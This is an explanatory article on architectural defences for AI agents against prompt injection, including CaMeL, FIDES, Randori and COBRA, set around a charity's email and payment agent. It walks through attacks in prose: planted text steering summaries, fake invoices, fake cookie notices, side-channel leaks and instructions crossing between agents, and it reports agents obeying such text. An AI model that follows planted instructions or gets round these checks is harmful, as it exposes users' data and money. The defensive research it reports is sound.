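Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into simulations that it can replay many times, with Beam or other models. These replays may be the most useful part for comparing defences. If Beam makes a bad payment, researchers will be able to replay the moment before it with one change, such as a different model or different safeguards, and see whether the agent makes the payment again. Freysa's loss happened only once, and nobody has recreated the conditions, so people can only guess at its cause.

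## Defences whose guarantees do not depend on secrecy

Andon Labs puts spending limits on Beam that hold even if an attacker has completely fooled the model and knows what the limits are. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agents in general. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with today's kind of language model, so their designs limit what each agent can do.

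These designs try to make it impossible for attackers to cause particular actions, so that many attackers with a full record of past attempts can do no more than the first attacker could.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. Suppose someone at the charity tells an assistant to summarise Tuesday's meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, Priya. Several outside guests can edit the notes. Going by the description in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would work like this:

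1. A planning model sees the request and a list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program for the whole task.

2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model doesn't see what they return.

3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so all it can do is return text to the program.

4. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The labels carry over to anything made from that value, so the summary counts as untrusted because the notes do.

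5. Before each action, the software checks a fixed rule for that tool. For example, the rule for changing a password requires the new password to come from the user. If a check fails, CaMeL can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot.

The program for this task might be:

```
notes = read_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
summary = second_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
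address = look_up_contact("Priya")
send_email(address, summary)
```

A hostile guest can write anything in the notes, but most of it will have no effect.

| What the planted text tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Email the notes to a stranger as well | Fails, because the program sends only one email |
| Pay an invoice or delete the file | Fails, because the program has no such step |
| Send the summary to a different address | Fails, because the address comes from the charity's contacts |
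| Hide a decision that the trustees made | Can succeed |
| Add false bank details for a supplier | Can succeed |

The third attack could have worked if the request had been to email the summary to the address given in the notes. The planted text could then have changed the address without changing the program. Only a rule could have stopped the email, such as one that allows the summary to be sent only to people with permission to read the notes.

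CaMeL controls who receives the email, but not whether the summary is true. Priya might trust false bank details more because they came from the charity's own assistant, so she would still need to phone the supplier to check them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if the second model obeys every planted instruction.

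The guarantee assumes that the software works correctly and that the user's request is safe. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) object to the second assumption because attackers can trick users too. For example, a user who pastes a stranger's message into a request gives that message directly to the planning model.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s to track where data can go inside a program. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), relies more heavily on this technique. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, its designers assume that the model, its instructions and its tool descriptions are all public.

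Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If Priya, Sam and Alex may read the minutes, and Priya, Sam and Jo may read the budget, only Priya and Sam may read an email that draws on both. FIDES can then enforce two basic rules:

- The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision or its details.
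- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

An operator can relax the first rule for some details, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address. The second rule limits where private information can go, but it doesn't stop planted text from influencing the agent.

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance, while the one in FIDES chooses one step at a time. If the FIDES model read a stranger's email directly, everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the planning model only the name. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the email's contents.

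Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about the email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, which carries one bit of information, or to one of eight categories, which carries three bits. A stranger could still cause a wrong answer, but couldn't fit a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that changing the secret data can't change what an outsider sees as long as the agent takes the same steps. The proof doesn't cover what outsiders can learn from the agent's choice of steps or from how long those steps take. If the charity's agent sends a public thank-you message only for gifts over £1,000, the message reveals that the gift was over £1,000 even if it doesn't mention the amount. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent the agent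 from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

### Simpler ways to restrict an agent

A small charity may not be able to label all its data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler test. An attacker may be able to steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three blocks that route. For example, the charity could let an agent read and answer strangers' emails but give it no access to donors' records. Or it could let the agent read both the emails and the records but give it no way to send anything out.

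The restriction works only if it covers every way data can leave, including in the addresses of links and web requests. It also fails if the two agents share a memory that recombines the three abilities. The test covers only data theft, so an agent with no private data could still pay a false invoice if it had access to the bank account.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that restrict agents in other ways.

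| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ask for any action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
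| Two models | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps that came before the removal |

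The third pattern would suit a charity that wants an agent to find this month's invoices and forward them to its accountant. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can get that file forwarded, which an attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice, but they can't make the agent send other files.

### How much useful work the agents still do

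These restrictions prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Costa and colleagues measured this by running GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, without attacks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
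| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four types fell from 84% to 42% when the rules applied to an ordinary agent, and to 50% with FIDES. Hiding untrusted text recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the rules. Some of the remaining failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing one stored item with another. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model, completing 68% of travel tasks.

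Better models help with planning, but they can't complete a task that the rules forbid. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its rules off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with either model.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They report that it completed 49 tasks, blocked 26 and failed at the other 22 because its plan didn't do what the user wanted. The test included no attacks, so all 26 blocks were false positives.

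Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the data, though the loss seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without its data rules on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to complete together. On average, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Many failures came from tasks in which the agent had to look something up before it was clear that another step was needed.

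The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to prepare for windows and buttons it can't see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance. The undefended agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had completed 109 tasks. CaMeL completed 62 of them (57%) when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. A real user would also have to work out which of the five attempts had succeeded, and some actions, such as payments, are not safe to repeat.

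The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step. The charity might accept double the cost for an agent that pays invoices, but would find it hard to justify 30 times the cost for one that answers routine email.

### What the attack tests add

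When a design's guarantee has been proved, an attack test mainly checks whether the software and the rules match the design. In Costa and colleagues' test, 152 attacks worked on the ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules off and none with its rules on. AgentDojo had counted three successes against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers excluded them after checking by hand. Their reasons included that the rules allowed the action or that the attack changed only some text, so false content may still have got through.

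They also had an advantage that a real operator wouldn't have, because they labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The charity would have to guess where attacks might come from, and it would have no protection against attacks from a source it wrongly labelled as trusted.

In Garby and colleagues' test of CaMeL, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules off and none of 588 with them on. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations were a harder test of the rules, because the plan already contained steps that the attacker could use.

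Two of the attacks that succeeded without rules came from a task in which the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any tool. This was technically consistent with CaMeL's principle that outside text can't add a branch, but it gave the attacker almost complete control.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, Randori, in which the planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data before seeing it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its rules on. The comparison favours Randori, though, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules.

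Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the planning model couldn't approve untrusted data, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks. An agent that obeys a payment request in a file isn't safe from whoever writes the file unless something outside the file confirms the payment.

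### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail if the charity's assistant passes the summary to a separate email agent. If the assistant writes "Send this to Priya:" followed by the summary, the email agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Any instruction hidden in the summary then reaches the email agent's planning model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data rules switched on. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details over a chat service. An instruction planted in the database made the last agent also email the details to an outsider. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any group of two or more such agents loses the guarantee if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

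Their remedy separates the message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions and can't include anything that came from a tool. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planning model can't see. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the remedy. All the attacks that got past CaMeL had crossed from one agent to another. AgentDojo's attacks are static and weren't designed to exploit this gap, so an attacker who knew about it would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time against agents with only CaMeL.

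### Rules that miss the danger

A guarantee is only as good as the rules the software enforces. CaMeL checks each action just before the agent takes it, so it is hard to express rules about what must happen earlier or later. The charity might need a rule against paying a new account before someone has phoned the supplier. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the order of steps in CaMeL's program before any of them run. If it finds a violation, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can try to write a better program.

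In a test on seven unsafe plans for handling a security alert, such as disconnecting a computer without approval, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Six of the plans were chosen to break rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what kinds of rules CaMeL misses but not how often real plans would break them. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's own checks, because some facts, such as who can open a shared file, are known only when the program runs.

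Rules also need maintenance. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules, and suggest keeping all the rules in one place. A charity with only five tools could ask someone outside to check all its rules in an afternoon.

The software that enforces the rules can contain mistakes too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. In their own system, they avoid such mistakes by using Lean to check proofs about the program that actually runs the agent. The proofs don't show whether an operator has labelled the data correctly or written sensible rules.

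### Secrets that leak without anyone sending them

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL indirectly. The first involves steps that a program skips. Suppose a program starts with a public note saying "rich" and erases it if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the note as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program leaves the note alone, so it stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write such a program directly, because the planning model writes it from the user's request, but the model could produce one by accident.

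The second leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL requests another, and whether a rule blocked the first attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. One bit may not matter, but the software that handles retries doesn't track how many have leaked. If the balance is a whole number of pounds below £1,048,576, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Tallam and Miller add that an outsider could learn a secret number by counting how often the agent repeats a visible action, or by watching for errors and delays. They suggest limiting repetitions, combining many small requests into one and making different outcomes take the same time.

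Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, accept that their version still has the first problem. It avoids the second because it never retries a failed program. Randori retries only in a simulated world, before it touches any real data, so its failures can't reveal anything secret. These are good answers to the two leaks, but removing all timing differences would make an agent slower and is probably unnecessary for most charities.

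### False information that steers an approved plan

Foerster and colleagues showed how an attacker can do harm without adding a step to an agent's plan. Many plans for using a website include closing any pop-up that asks about cookies. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it, which took it to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because false information leads the agent down a branch that the plan already contains.

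Knowing the defence does help attackers here. Foerster and colleagues assume that attackers know the task and tools and can roughly predict the plan. Attackers still can't make the agent do anything outside the plan, but they can look for the step inside it that is most useful to them. A public record of earlier tasks would make the plans easier to predict.

One defence against the attack compared the picture on the screen with the page's code, and another used a second model to check the first. Both failed against some versions of the attack. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also interrupted more ordinary tasks.

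*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a defence that relies less on recognising fakes. COBRA decides in advance what each branch may do, including which web requests it may make. The branch for closing a cookie notice would have no reason to open a new site, so COBRA could block a request to do so even if the notice looked genuine. These limits work less well for a branch that needs to visit unfamiliar sites, such as one that compares prices.

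### People who approve everything

When a rule would block a useful action, the system can ask the user to approve it. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers may try to deceive the user.

Software can guarantee that no payment happens without approval, but the approver may still miss a false invoice. Suppose the approver is a trustee who wrongly approves one false invoice in 20. If 40 strangers each send a false invoice and the trustee's decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A run of strange invoices could lower that chance by making the trustee suspicious, or raise it by making the trustee tired.

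Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The agent could read a calendar without asking, request a quick confirmation before moving a file and require stronger approval before sending money. People would then get fewer requests and might read the important ones more carefully.

The approver also needs information that the attacker didn't write. If the charity's trustee sees only the agent's summary of an invoice, planted text could have changed that summary. A screen that shows the account number from the actual payment order next to the one the charity used last time would be much harder to manipulate, and phoning the supplier is better still.

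### Which checks the charity could publish

The charity could safely publish a rule that its agent pays only accounts on an approved list, as long as the agent can't edit the list. A stranger who reads the rule still can't get a new account added by writing a clever email.

An agent's spending limit can also be public, but it has to apply to the total. If the agent may pay up to £500 at a time, forty strangers who know this could ask for £500 each and take £20,000. A limit of £1,000 a day for the whole account caps that day's loss at £1,000, even if one person sends requests under many names. Attackers could still use up the limit each day and delay payments to real suppliers. They could also take £10,000 over ten days if nobody noticed, so someone needs to check the account regularly.

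Ordinary code can also enforce a rule that has to stay secret, such as a list of banned words, which senders could avoid if they knew them. The list of approved accounts and the spending limit are safe to publish because they depend on facts that an email's sender can't change.

A model-based monitor usually judges text that the attacker wrote. It may always miss some wording, and nobody can currently prove otherwise for a general language model. An attacker who knows how the monitor works, or sees which messages it blocked, can find that wording more easily, as the attacks on published filters showed.

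Such a monitor can still slow attackers down, as PIGuard did, because they have to fool it as well as the agent. It can also look for problems that fixed rules can't describe, such as a summary of the meeting notes that mentions bank details when the meeting was about something else. If it misses one, the approved list still stops the agent from paying the false account, and Priya can phone the supplier before anyone adds that account to the list.
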